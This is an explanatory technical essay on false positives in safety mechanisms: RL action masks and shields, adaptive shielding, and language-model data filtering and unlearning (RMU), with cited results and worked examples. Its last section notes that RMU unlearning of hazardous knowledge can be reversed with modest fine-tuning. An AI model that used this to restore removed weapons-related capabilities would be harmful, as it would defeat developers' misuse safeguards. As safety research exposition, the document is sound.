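The linear assumption can also lead the filter to remove an action in situations where nobody has tried it. Suppose a coding agent has a command for deleting folders, and the filter describes a folder only by its age. The signal flags no deletions of new folders and 45% of deletions of one-year-old folders, so the command is valid for both. A straight line through these points predicts 90% for two-year-old folders. With the Zork settings, the filter would need only about 28 tries at each of the first two ages to remove the command for two-year-old folders, even though those folders might contain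 only abandoned temporary files that are safe to delete.

Once the filter has removed the delete command for two-year-old folders, it gets no more data on what happens when the agent deletes them, a problem called one-sided feedback. Further data on newer folders only increase the filter's confidence in its straight-line fit.

The removal applies only to certain states, though, so a better description of those states can reverse it. The agent still uses the command on newer folders, and the filter still has a model of it. If an engineer adds a feature for temporary files, the filter can learn from new temporary folders and apply what it learns to old ones. Deleting the command everywhere would have prevented this, because the agent would never use it again and would produce no data for learning the new feature's weight.

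Zahavy and colleagues' neural-network version does revise its removals. A network learns the features, and the program periodically refits the linear model using the latest features and the records in its memory, so an action removed in some state can return after the next refit. The memory has limited space, so an action blocked everywhere would presumably return once the program had overwritten all the records against it. This is a re-admission procedure of sorts, but it depends on the size of the memory and would return dangerous actions along with safe ones.

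### What the agent learns about a blocked action

After an engineer corrects a filter that has been blocking a safe action, whether the agent uses that action depends on what it learned while the action was blocked.

Masking an action usually teaches the policy nothing about it. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) explains that a masked action gives the policy no learning signal, whereas an allowed action with a disappointing result becomes less likely. The policy therefore learns to avoid poor legal moves more strongly than illegal ones.

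If the filter rejects an action without a penalty, the agent may learn to value it highly. Seurin, Preux and Pietquin (2019), in *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, point out that a rejected action looks to the agent like one with no effect. The agent earns nothing and stays where it is, so Q-learning values the action at γ times the value of the best action in that state. With γ, the discount factor, at 0.99, that is only 1% less, so the agent keeps trying the rejected action. In a maze where only 3 of 15 actions worked in any given room, an ordinary agent reached the exit only 20% of the time.

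Seurin and colleagues added a term to the training objective that pushes the value of every rejected action below that of the worst allowed one. Their agent attempted fewer forbidden actions and learned faster. They consider this gentler than removal, because removing a valid action "can irreversibly damage the policy". However, the term would also push the value of a safe action that the filter wrongly rejected below that of the worst allowed one.

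Abel and colleagues' catastrophe protocol is harsher still. When an action is blocked, the agent stays where it is and receives an extremely bad reward. It gets no sign that anyone intervened, so it can't tell a blocked action from a real disaster.

These differences affect how quickly the agent recovers. Suppose the blocked action is really worth 1, while the allowed actions are worth between 0.5 and 0.9. The filter is then corrected. Each time the agent tries an action, Q-learning moves its estimate of that action's value a tenth of the way to the true value.

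| What happened when the agent chose the action | Estimate when the block ends | Tries before the agent prefers it |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected without a penalty | 0.89 | 1 |
| Rejected, with the value pushed 0.1 below the worst allowed action | 0.4 | 18 |
| Masked, with the estimate still at its starting value of 0 | 0 | 22 |
| Rejected with a penalty of 200 | −199 | 73 |

These tries must all come from exploration, because until then the agent prefers another action. If it picks one of four actions at random on 20% of its visits, it tries this one about once every 20 visits, so 73 tries take about 1,460 visits. An agent that has stopped exploring would never use the action again, even though the filter now allows it.

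When a filter replaces the agent's proposed action with the nearest safe one, the agent can't tell how far its proposal was from being safe. Markgraf and colleagues show that it may therefore keep proposing actions outside the safe set. For example, if a filter limits a car's steering to 10 degrees, the agent may settle on proposing 15. If an engineer later raises the limit to 15, the car will immediately steer that sharply, even though the agent has never experienced the result.

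In tests on four control tasks, penalties based on the size of the correction often helped, but too large a penalty could make pendulum balancing much worse. In a navigation task where the best route passed close to obstacles, every remedy made one of the two algorithms perform slightly worse.

### Learned masks that make mistakes

*Reducing Action Space for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) masks actions according to their estimated causal effects and relies on an earlier proof that masking doesn't disrupt training. Like the convergence guarantees for shields, that proof doesn't show that the mask removed the right actions.

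*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* tests mask errors more directly in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, where the rules determine exactly which actions are valid. Agents trained with a correct mask scored between 30 and 46, depending on the type of network, but all fell to −0.9 when the researchers removed the mask. Like the Snake agents trained with a shield, they had never needed to learn which actions to avoid.

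Training without a mask led the agent to suppress valid actions. The action "descend" works only on a staircase. Even there, the probability of choosing it fell from 2.3% to below 0.01% within 50 million frames and stayed below 1% for more than 100 million frames.

The researchers then trained some agents to predict the mask, and replaced the correct mask with the predicted one after training. One version of the training gave more weight to errors that would change the agent's behaviour, and the other to cases that the predictor found difficult. These are the average scores:

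| Network | Weighted by behaviour: correct mask | Weighted by behaviour: learned mask | Weighted by difficulty: correct mask | Weighted by difficulty: learned mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 28.7 | 28.6 | 24.6 | 13.7 |
| Recurrent | 38.1 | 36.4 | 39.2 | 27.5 |
| Hybrid with a transformer | 48.8 | 43.2 | 45.0 | 21.2 |

Weighting errors by their effect on behaviour made the learned mask far more useful, but the hybrid agent still lost 11% of its score with a predictor that was about 99% accurate. Some of the loss may come from changing masks after training, since the agent had only acted under the correct one. High average accuracy can also hide errors on rare, important actions. A mask that always forbade "descend" would be right in almost every state but would prevent the agent from reaching the deeper floors.

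## Shields that give actions back as evidence grows

When a shield blocks an action only because data are scarce, more data can show that the action is safe. But the agent rarely takes blocked actions, so it gathers little data about them. In adaptive probabilistic shielding, the 2026 method whose reward dropped after some shield updates, the agent occasionally ignores the shield to gather more. Two other approaches gather evidence without ignoring the shield. One measures the conditions that would make the action dangerous, and the other checks how well a model predicts the results of other actions.

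Rebuilding a shield during learning is an older idea. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022) already combined learning a model of a partly unknown environment with computing shields for it.

### A range of possible risks

An adaptive shield works with a range for each unknown probability instead of a single estimate. Suppose the data put an action's risk of failure between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the top of the range and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the bottom and allows it. If the true risk is 15%, the robust shield has produced a false positive, and if it is 25%, the optimistic shield has produced a false negative. With enough data, the range narrows until both shields block the action or both allow it.

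This can take a lot of data. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* uses a range that extends on either side of the estimated probability by

η = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n),

where *n* is the number of tries and δ is the accepted chance that this one range is wrong. With 1,000 unknown probabilities and 95% confidence in all of them together, δ is 0.00005. Narrowing a range to 10–30% then takes about 530 tries. If the observed risk is 15%, a robust shield with a 20% limit needs a margin of 5 points, which takes about 2,120 tries.

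Under a 5% limit, even an action that has never failed needs 2,120 tries before the shield allows it again, because the formula gives the same margin whatever the observed risk. A better statistical method can sometimes return an action with about a tenth of the data. With the intervals that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used, the same action would need 207 tries at the same confidence.

By default, adaptive probabilistic shielding uses a simpler rule, which starts with a wide range and gives it the weight of up to ten imaginary tries. If the top of the range starts at 100%, it falls to 10/(10 + n) after *n* tries without a failure, and reaches 5% after 190. When the data contradict the range, the rule halves that weight so the range moves faster. The ranges eventually converge on the true probabilities, but there is no guarantee for a limited number of tries.

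### The learning loop

The method requires a list of the unsafe states and of the states that can follow each action. It doesn't require the probabilities. With the default settings, training works like this:

1. The program computes a first shield without any data. Almost every action looks too risky, so the shield mostly relies on a fallback rule that favours the actions with the lowest estimated risk.
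2. At each step, there is a 95% chance that the agent takes the action it values most among those the shield allows. Otherwise it picks at random from all the actions, including blocked ones.
3. The program records what happened, and the agent updates its estimate of the action's value.
4. After every 1,000 episodes, the program recalculates the ranges and computes a new shield. The shield aims to keep the risk of failure over the next 100 steps below 5%.

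The second step includes random choices because the loop can otherwise get stuck. A robust shield blocks an action that has failed in 30% of a thousand tries. With no data, the range of possible failure rates runs up to almost 100%, so the shield also blocks an action that nobody has tried. If the agent took only allowed actions, it would never collect data on the untried one, and every later shield would keep blocking it.

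*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* builds on a method for learning from fixed records that separates lack of data from poor results. If the records contain too few examples of an action in some state, the new policy takes that action there as often as the old policy did. It changes only how often it takes actions with enough examples. This assumes that the old policy was safe, and an action that the old policy never took stays unused. The shield that the paper adds can still remove an action for lack of data.

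Random exploration is a slow way to show that a blocked action is safe. With four actions, the agent tries a given blocked one on only 1.25% of its visits to a state, so 190 tries take about 15,200 visits. It also tries known dangers as often as unknown ones. The developers suggest directing exploration towards states and actions with little data, or starting with an optimistic shield and making it stricter later.

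### What the shield cost

The developers tested the method in five simulated environments with 202 to 2,000 states, running each of 21 configurations 100 times. One comparison agent had no shield but received penalties for safety violations. Another had an "oracle" shield, computed from the true probabilities.

In the gravity environment, the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well and must avoid crashing into it. These are the results for the final policies:

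| Shield | Average reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Oracle | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Adaptive, robust | 8.27 | 3.9% |

The agent with the oracle shield earned about 10.5 points less than the unshielded agent, which is roughly the reward lost by respecting the limit. The adaptive agent lost another 11.6 points because its shield had to learn the probabilities. Some of that further loss came from wrongly blocked actions and some from slower learning, but the totals don't show how much came from each.

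At the crossroads, the agent chooses between a safe road and a riskier one with a higher reward. Without a shield, it earned a reward of 9.57, but 40.1% of episodes were unsafe. With the adaptive shield, it earned 5.12 and had no unsafe episodes, so here it lost reward because the shield correctly blocked the risky road.

The shield did less well in the aircraft environment, where the agent has to avoid another plane that changes altitude at random. There, 8.3% of the final policy's episodes were unsafe, above the 5% limit. Learning the other plane's behaviour took more data than learning where fixed obstacles were, so the shield relied mostly on its fallback rule, which can't enforce the limit when every action exceeds it.

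How far ahead the shield looks also matters. In the gravity environment, extending the lookahead from 6 steps to 200 cut unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5% but also cut the average reward from 24.61 to 1.24. At the crossroads, the agent still took the risky road when the lookahead was 75 steps or fewer.

The developers also tested a version in which the agent could explore only actions the shield allowed. Once the shield had found one acceptable route, this agent eventually stopped trying anything new. In some environments the first route was good enough and the reward hardly changed. In the gravity environment and in "antlion", where an ant has to get around a predator, the restriction kept the agent from finding better routes.

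Exploring beyond the shield only partly solved the problem. In one antlion run of 10,000 episodes, agents with interval-based shields reached the goal along a few narrow paths. The unshielded agent and the oracle-shielded agent explored much more of the area around their routes.

### Relearning after an update

The temporary drops in reward occurred in three of the environments, after the first update at 1,000 episodes. That update usually changed the shield the most, because it replaced a shield computed without data. The agent had learned which actions worked well under the old restrictions, and some of those actions were no longer allowed or no longer made sense under the new ones.

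An agent may take a very long time to benefit from a restored action that lies off its usual route. In the earlier corridor example, while the door on the third step is blocked, the agent learns to take the detour, worth 0.387, and values a first step towards the door at only 0.314.

After the shield unblocks the door, the agent still prefers the detour, so it goes through the door only if it explores in the right direction three times in a row. With four actions and 5% exploration, the chance is 0.0125³, or about one in 512,000 per attempt. The earlier estimates of 1 to 73 tries before an agent prefers a restored action are for an agent that regularly visits the state where the action is useful. Here an engineer would do better to start some training episodes at the door.

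Updating the shield more often doesn't reliably help. The table gives the average reward of the final policy, with the share of unsafe episodes in brackets:

| Episodes between updates | Antlion | Sinkholes | Gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | −10.74 (9.7%) | 78.71 (5.4%) | −2.32 (0.0%) |
| 500 | −10.46 (11.0%) | 84.78 (4.1%) | 2.95 (1.9%) |
| 1,000 | 5.27 (4.5%) | 57.05 (3.6%) | 8.27 (3.9%) |
| 2,000 | 6.06 (4.0%) | 57.93 (3.6%) | 12.92 (8.2%) |

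In antlion, the agents with the most frequent updates earned less and were less safe, possibly because an early update uses little data and commits the agent to the first acceptable route. In sinkholes, where the agent must reach distant goals without falling into holes, frequent updates raised the reward. The developers found no update interval that was best in every environment.

### When caution favours the familiar route

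A robust shield can also make an agent less safe. Suppose an agent has often used one route, and its estimated risk is between 7% and 9%. Another route has a true risk of 2%, but the agent has hardly tried it, so its estimated risk ranges from 0% to 30%. In the worst case, both routes exceed a 5% limit. The fallback rule then selects the familiar route, because 9% is lower than 30%, and the agent collects more data on the worse route.

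The developers believe this happened in the aircraft environment, where robust shields didn't always produce safer policies than optimistic ones. In the example, an optimistic shield would compare 7% with 0% and let the agent try the unfamiliar route. It would do the same if that route's true risk were 25%, and the agent would discover the higher risk by failing.

### Measuring conditions without trying the action

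Sometimes engineers know why an action might be dangerous but don't know how dangerous current conditions are. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that uses measurements of those conditions. An expert writes a model with unknown quantities, such as the slope of a railway track, and proves that the permitted actions are safe whenever the slope stays below a stated bound. As the train takes measurements, the program tightens the bound, and the shield can allow more actions under the same proof.

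Suppose a train travels at 20 metres per second and its brakes can slow it by 1 metre per second every second, but a downhill slope might cancel up to half of that. On the steepest slope, the train needs 20²/(2 × 0.5) = 400 metres to stop, so the shield forbids it to accelerate within 400 metres of the station. (A real shield also adds the distance the train covers before its next decision.) On level track, the train could stop within 200 metres, so many of these blocks would be false positives.

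The train can measure the slope's effect on its speed, but with some noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the expert accepts a one in 100 million chance that the bound is wrong. A single reading of zero then only bounds the effect at 0.56, which doesn't help because the expert already knew it was at most 0.5. Averaging 25 such readings lowers the bound to 0.11 and the stopping distance to 225 metres. The shield can now let the train accelerate closer to the station, although the train has never tried it there.

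Readings taken further away are less informative about the slope ahead. Under the model's assumptions, the slope's effect changes by at most *k* per metre, so a reading taken *d* metres away adds *kd* to the bound. Using more readings reduces the noise but may mean including more distant ones. Feng and colleagues let the agent learn how to balance the two. Small batches of readings worked better on irregular tracks with precise sensors, and large batches worked better on smooth tracks with noisy sensors.

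Each time the train uses noisy readings to tighten its bound, it uses up part of the total chance of failure that the designers accept. If they accept one in 10 million per episode, the train could tighten its bound ten times at the error rate above. After that it would remain as safe as before, but any actions still wrongly blocked would stay blocked until the end of the episode.

The agent has to choose which readings to combine without seeing their values, and it can't reuse a reading at a later step. These rules stop it from picking only favourable readings. If the model is right, the chance of any safety violation is then at most the budget.

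Feng and colleagues compared this shield with a fixed one and with no shield, using three random seeds for each task. The table gives the average return after training and the average number of crashes that the unshielded agent had during training:

| Task | No shield | Crashes without a shield | Fixed shield | Adaptive shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on a fixed hilly track | 8.3 | 111 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
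| Train on varied tracks, irregular relative to sensor noise | 10.0 | 103 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Train on varied tracks, smooth relative to sensor noise | 9.5 | 94 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | 326 | −5.0 | 4.2 |
| Aircraft avoiding another plane | 6.7 | 987 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

Neither shielded agent ever crashed. The agents with the fixed shield also had access to measurements, but their shield didn't change in response. The difference between the last two columns is therefore good evidence of how much the fixed shield's unnecessary blocks reduced performance. On the varied tracks, for example, the difference was 3.3 points.

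In the bridge task, the robot has to cross a river but can see the bridge only from nearby with its lamp on. The fixed shield kept it from learning to cross. With the adaptive shield, the robot learned to approach the river, switch on the lamp and walk along the bank until it found the bridge. Looking for the bridge was safe, so the robot didn't have to test the river by stepping into it.

This approach requires expert work. Across the case studies, the shields required 32 formal proofs. Software could do 27 with little or no help, and the other five could each take an experienced user up to an hour. The expert also has to know in advance which unknown quantities matter. If the model treats brake strength as known and wrongly assumes the brakes are weak, measuring the slope won't correct that error.

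The proofs require that new measurements never make the shield stricter. This is reasonable for a hill, which doesn't change, but not for brakes, which wear out. Designers would have to model the wear or discard old measurements from time to time. In most of their experiments, Feng and colleagues reset the bounds at the start of each episode.

### Adjusting the margin to recent prediction errors

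*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) studies robots whose physical conditions, such as friction and mass, change between episodes. A neural network learns a set of basic movement patterns in advance. During an episode, the program finds the mixture of these patterns that best matches the robot's recent movements and uses it to predict the result of each proposed action.

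When the robot is close to a hazard, the shield samples several actions from the policy and gives each a safety score:

predicted safety margin − 2LΓ.

The safety margin could be the distance to the nearest obstacle. *L* limits how fast the margin can change with the robot's position. Γ is an allowance for prediction errors, which the program sets from recent errors using conformal prediction. In the basic form of this method, with 99 past errors and a 2% failure rate, Γ is the 98th smallest error. The adaptive version keeps adjusting Γ as conditions change.

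Suppose *L* is 1 and the model predicts that an action will leave 20 centimetres of clearance. If Γ is 12 centimetres, the score is −4 and the shield blocks the action. If the predictions improve and Γ falls to 8, the score rises to 4 and the shield can allow the action, even though the robot hasn't tried it. Γ can also rise again, so the shield becomes stricter when the floor gets slippery and the predictions get worse.

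However, the errors come only from actions the robot took. If the model predicts gentle turns well and sharp turns badly, and the robot has made only gentle ones, a small Γ may give false confidence about a sharp turn. This is the selective-labels problem again, but here it could lead the shield to allow a dangerous action.

The guarantee is also weaker than the one for the train. Kwon and colleagues prove that the long-run share of unsafe steps is at most

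δ + ε(1 − δ),

where δ is the failure rate of the predictions and ε accounts for steps at which the shield can't find a safe action. With δ at 2% and ε at 0, up to 20 steps in every 1,000 could be unsafe. With ε at 5%, the limit rises to 69. If no sampled action has a positive score, the shield executes the one with the highest score, which may still be unsafe.

Some false positives would remain even if the predictions were perfect. When several actions pass the check, the shield picks at random from the *k* with the highest safety scores, so it skips a safe action with a lower score even if that action would earn far more reward. The shield could also miss a good action because the policy didn't propose it.

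In simulated tests with two robots and four tasks, Kwon and colleagues combined the shield with a training method that discourages risky actions. The combination balanced reward and safety better than six established methods, including under physical conditions outside the training range. The full check ran on about 7% to 29% of steps, depending on the task. That figure measures how often the robot came near a hazard, not how many safe actions the shield blocked.

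### Choosing a method by the cause of the block

Suppose a shield keeps a delivery robot off a safe ramp. The right way to restore the robot's access depends on why the shield blocks the ramp.

If the robot hasn't used the ramp enough to show that it is safe, an adaptive probabilistic shield can allow it again through exploration. But the robot would have to drive up the ramp many times to gather good evidence. That is fine in a simulator, and perhaps with a slow robot on a low ramp, but not if one fall could injure somebody.

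If the shield blocks the ramp because it might be icy, the robot can measure friction on nearby ground, provided the engineers included friction as an unknown in a proved model. The assumptions could still be wrong, for example if friction changes more sharply from place to place than the model allows. If the shield blocks the ramp because its predictions are poor, better predictions may be enough to make the ramp available again. The risk in that case is that driving on flat ground provides too little information about slopes.

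Finally, an engineer may have listed the ramp as unsafe by mistake, in which case it stays closed until a person changes the list. Exploration can't correct the mistake, because the program would record every successful trip up the ramp as a safety violation. Better measurements and predictions would only confirm that the robot was on the ramp.

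## Removing capabilities from a language model's weights

Masks and shields stop an agent from using an action, but the developers of a language model can go further and remove the ability itself. They might do this so that the model doesn't know enough to help someone build a biological weapon. They can filter the training text before the model learns from it, or remove the skill afterwards by unlearning. (A classifier on a deployed model only blocks the answer and leaves the skill in place.)

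Data filtering and unlearning both depend on judgements that can be wrong. In data filtering, a program decides whether each document is hazardous, and a false positive is a harmless document that it discards. In unlearning, developers choose a forget set, which is text representing the knowledge to remove, and a retain set, which represents the knowledge to keep. A false positive here is a harmless skill that the forget set covers, or one so closely related to it that unlearning removes it too.

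For a language model, the lost action is answering a certain kind of request, such as a nursing student's question about how a virus enters a cell. The model may give her a confident wrong answer instead of refusing, so over-refusal tests, which count refusals, could miss the loss.

### Discarding documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some with and some without text related to biological threats. They used a public set of questions and scientific papers on neighbouring topics as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

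Their simplest filter discards any document containing at least two of 6,178 terms that another language model extracted from the papers. The terms include "coronaviruses", "inactivated vaccine" and "bioinformatics", so the filter also discards many documents about ordinary medicine. It discarded 8.42% of the 410 million web documents in the main training set, or about 35 million.

In a test on labelled documents, the list caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. More than a third of the test documents were hazardous, surely a much higher share than on the web, so the percentage of flagged documents that were harmless was probably even higher in the real training set. O'Brien and colleagues also built a classifier to recheck flagged documents. When they set it to discard only documents that it scored as more likely hazardous than not, it removed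 0.94% of the web documents. If those scores are right, about 31 million of the 35 million discarded documents, or 89%, were harmless.

For some models, O'Brien and colleagues used the classifier with a much stricter threshold, discarding any flagged document that scored above about 1%. They say they deliberately erred towards removing too much. If the scores were accurate probabilities, the break-even rule would justify this threshold for a team that considers keeping a hazardous document about 94 times as bad as losing a harmless one. Even after the recheck, the discarded text included an article about a college basketball tournament cut short by the pandemic, a news report on oil prices, and a programmer's question about protecting code from reverse engineering.

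Filtering smaller pieces of text can avoid some of this waste. *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering* describes a method that removes individual tokens (words or parts of words) instead of whole documents. In principle, the basketball article could lose a few words about the pandemic and keep the rest. In tests that targeted medical knowledge, this method removed it more effectively than document filtering did and preserved more knowledge of related fields.

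### How much the filtered models lost

Although the filter discarded many documents, the filtered models lost little that the researchers could measure. O'Brien and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text, so comparing the filtered and unfiltered models shows roughly what the discarded documents would have taught. Feedback from a filtered model alone is one-sided, because it reflects only the documents that the filter kept.

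They tried four combinations of the word list and the classifier at different stages of training. Accuracy on difficult questions about the targeted topics fell from 43% to between 34% and 37% (guessing would score 25%). The average on four general tests was about 56% without a filter and between 55.5% and 57.9% with one.

One of the four tests was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. All four filtered models scored lower on it than the unfiltered model, by 0.1 to 1.8 points. Three of them still had a higher average across the four tests, mostly because they got better at predicting the last word of a passage. The drops on MMLU may be due to chance, or partly intended, since the exam includes virology. But none of the four tests includes much about the economic effects of the pandemic, a subject that O'Brien and colleagues found among the harmless documents their filter often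 discarded, so a model could get noticeably worse at that subject and lose almost no points.

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, also reports little loss of harmless skills. The researchers trained pairs of models from scratch on equal numbers of documents, filtering text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of one model's data. At their chosen threshold, accuracy on questions about hazardous topics fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, a loss of a third of the model's advantage over guessing, which would score 25%. None of the tests of harmless skills showed a significant drop. When the researchers made the filter too aggressive, performance in ordinary chemistry and biology fell most.

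They also found that a classifier's test score can be a poor predictor of how well it filters. The classifier that did best on artificial test documents needed too much computation to run on every document, so they tried using it to recheck those flagged by a less demanding classifier. A model trained on the data filtered this way scored slightly higher on hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that real training documents differed too much from the artificial ones.

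In a smaller experiment, reported in *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. A weak filter discarded only the biology articles. A strict one also discarded articles on the neighbouring subjects of medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment, in case they contained some biology.

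The strict filter did the most damage to the model's performance in those three related fields. The weak filter also made the model worse at them, even though it kept all the articles labelled with those fields, presumably because biology articles help a model understand medicine. Both filters made the model better at history, geography and culture, because the model spent more of its training on them. An average over all subjects could therefore have improved while medicine got worse.

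### An unlearning objective

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced an unlearning method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, which later studies often use for comparison. It works on activations, the numbers that a layer of the model computes for each token of text. RMU adjusts the weights to make this total as small as possible:

L = L_forget + α L_retain.

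The forget term is the average, over tokens *t* in the forget set, of

‖M(t) − c·u‖².

M(t) is the list of activations that the model being trained computes for token t at a chosen layer. The direction u is random but fixed throughout training, and c sets the target size of the activations. Minimising this term pushes the activations for hazardous text towards the same meaningless target, which makes them hard for later layers to use.

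The retain term is the average, over tokens in the retain set, of

‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖²,

where M₀(t) is what the original model computes for the same token. This term penalises any change in how the model processes the text it is supposed to keep. The weight α sets how much that matters compared with forgetting. For Zephyr-7B, a model with seven billion weights, Li and colleagues set *c* to 6.5 and α to 1,200. They changed weights in only three layers.

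Neither term applies to text outside the forget and retain sets. Li and colleagues used a general collection of Wikipedia articles as the retain set. They had also collected ordinary biology and computing texts, but RMU worked better when the retain set was clearly different from the forget set. If the two were similar, the model could relearn what it was meant to forget.

The choice of forget set can also put a harmless skill at risk. Li and colleagues found their cybersecurity texts by searching for terms such as "fuzzing", which means feeding a program unusual inputs to see whether it breaks. Both attackers and programmers who want to fix their own software do this. Li and colleagues then used a language model to rate the texts, and put only those rated as strongly about offensive hacking into the forget set.

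### How a neighbouring skill disappears

Suppose a tiny model computes a single activation by adding the weights of the features in a text. A text about turning viruses into weapons has a "virus" feature and a "weapon" feature. An introductory virology text has only the "virus" feature, and everyday text has neither. Unlearning has to change the activation for the weapons text by 10.

If the retain set contains only everyday text, training changes the virus and weapon weights equally, because both contribute equally to the activation it is trying to move. Adding introductory virology to the retain set keeps the virus weight where it was:

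| Retain set | Change in virus weight | Change in weapon weight | Effect on weapons text | Effect on introductory virology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday text | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Everyday text and introductory virology | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

With the better retain set, the model loses just as much weapons knowledge but retains its virology knowledge. This works only because the model has a separate weapon feature. If it represented weapons and virology texts identically, no retain set could protect one while the other changed.

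Li and colleagues found the same kind of damage in real models. The table shows accuracy before and after they used RMU to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge:

| MMLU subject | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| College biology | 68.1% → 63.2% | 88.9% → 84.0% | 82.6% → 81.3% |
| Virology | 52.4% → 25.9% | 57.2% → 22.3% | 50.0% → 34.3% |
| College computer science | 50.0% → 49.0% | 63.0% → 57.0% | 64.0% → 67.0% |
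| Computer security | 65.0% → 45.0% | 84.0% → 46.0% | 80.0% → 58.0% |
| All subjects | 58.1% → 57.1% | 72.6% → 70.6% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

Zephyr-7B's virology score fell almost to the 25% expected from guessing, but its overall score fell by only one point. If all 57 subjects count equally, losing 26.5 points in one of them lowers the average by less than half a point. A developer who accepted any overall drop of up to two points would have approved all three models. Under that rule, Zephyr-7B's scores could fall to the level of guessing in four subjects like virology.

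Li and colleagues say that RMU removed too much, including introductory material. They also chose not to unlearn chemistry because they weren't sure the safety benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

### Which skills lie too close

Even perfect unlearning would cause some loss in neighbouring fields, just as the weak filter did when it removed biology from Wikipedia. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) therefore compares an unlearned model with one retrained from scratch without the data to be forgotten, and counts only the damage that retraining would have avoided. It proves that, for simple models and some common unlearning methods, this extra damage is concentrated on examples that the model represents internally in a similar way to the forgotten ones.

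*What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports the same pattern in language models. The closer a retained example was to the forget set, the more the model's answer changed after unlearning. The paper's remedy is to train more often on retained examples near the forget set. Li and colleagues instead chose a retain set clearly different from the forget set. Which approach works better probably depends on how well the model can separate harmless examples from hazardous ones.

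Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested how much this separation matters in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* by training six models of the same size on the same Wikipedia text, using a training method that separated biology from other knowledge to different degrees. They then removed biology from each model with three unlearning methods. The first was RMU. The second trained the model to predict biology text badly and other text well. The third kept training on other text while pushing the weights as far as possible from their original values.

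They compared the models at the same level of forgetting. Under RMU and the method that trained the model to predict biology badly, damage to other knowledge was about four times as great in the most entangled model as in the best-separated ones. Under the third method it was 1.3 times as great, with overlapping margins of error. The training may have changed more than the degree of separation, as the researchers point out, but the data and the unlearning methods were the same for every model.

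Wybitul and colleagues also measured prediction error in medicine, chemistry and earth science, which were in neither the forget set nor the retain set. Unlearning did more damage to these fields than to distant subjects. RMU did by far the least damage to them, which seems to conflict with the collapse in virology scores. But an average over three broad fields could hide the loss of one small subject, and the two studies used very different models.

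Developers can try to protect neighbouring skills more directly. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) says that existing methods of this type disturb activations regardless of which features they affect, and proposes a more selective version. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) describes a method that uses 16 small batches of retained text to calculate which weight changes would affect retained skills, then removes those changes from the unlearning update. In the toy example, the original update changes the virus and weapon weights equally. If the retained batches include introductory virology, the method removes the change to the virus weight and leaves only the change to the weapon weight. If nobody thought to include virology, the method protects no more than the toy example's first retain set did.

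This is a reason to identify related skills before unlearning. *PreUnlearn* (2026) proposes measuring the damage with separate scores for the forget set and for held-out passages on closely related subjects. A separate virology score would have made the damage to Zephyr-7B obvious.

### Restoring a skill

If a developer discovers that a filter discarded harmless documents the model needed, the most complete repair is to put them back and train the model again. This requires the developer to have kept the discarded text, or at least a record of where it came from. One full training run for O'Brien and colleagues took about 15,600 GPU hours, or five days on 128 GPUs. Their most computationally demanding filter added only 0.83% to the computation for a run, so retraining would take about 120 times as much computation as the filtering did. One bad entry on a word list is unlikely to justify retraining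 a much larger model.

Another option, which takes less compute, is to fine-tune the existing model, which means training it further on legitimate examples of the missing skill. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each of their Wikipedia models on equal amounts of biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as a model that had never lost that knowledge. The last column compares the amount of biology text each model needed with the roughly 137 million tokens of biology in the original training set.

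| How they removed biology | Biology text needed to restore it | Share of the original biology text |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 13 million tokens | 9% |
| Weak filter | 85 million tokens | 62% |
| Strict filter | 92 million tokens | 67% |
| Deleting a separate module | 92 million tokens | 67% |

The more thorough a removal is, the harder it is to undo if it was a mistake. RMU can be undone by training on 13 million tokens, and research on reversing unlearning has repeatedly recovered knowledge that seemed to be gone. This is a weakness for developers worried about misuse, but it helps a developer who removed a harmless skill by mistake. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained resisted fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the targeted material. That resistance is very useful if the filter was right, but it makes a wrongly removed skill much harder to restore.

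Fine-tuning can also restore too much. In the toy example with only everyday text in the retain set, unlearning changed the virus and weapon weights by 5 each. Fine-tuning on introductory virology would return the virus weight to its original value, which would repair virology but also undo half of the change to the weapons text. Starting again from the original model with virology in the retain set would repair virology and keep the full change to the weapons text. Developers therefore have a good reason to keep a secure copy of the original weights. Developers who filter the training data instead have no such copy unless they also train an unfiltered model.

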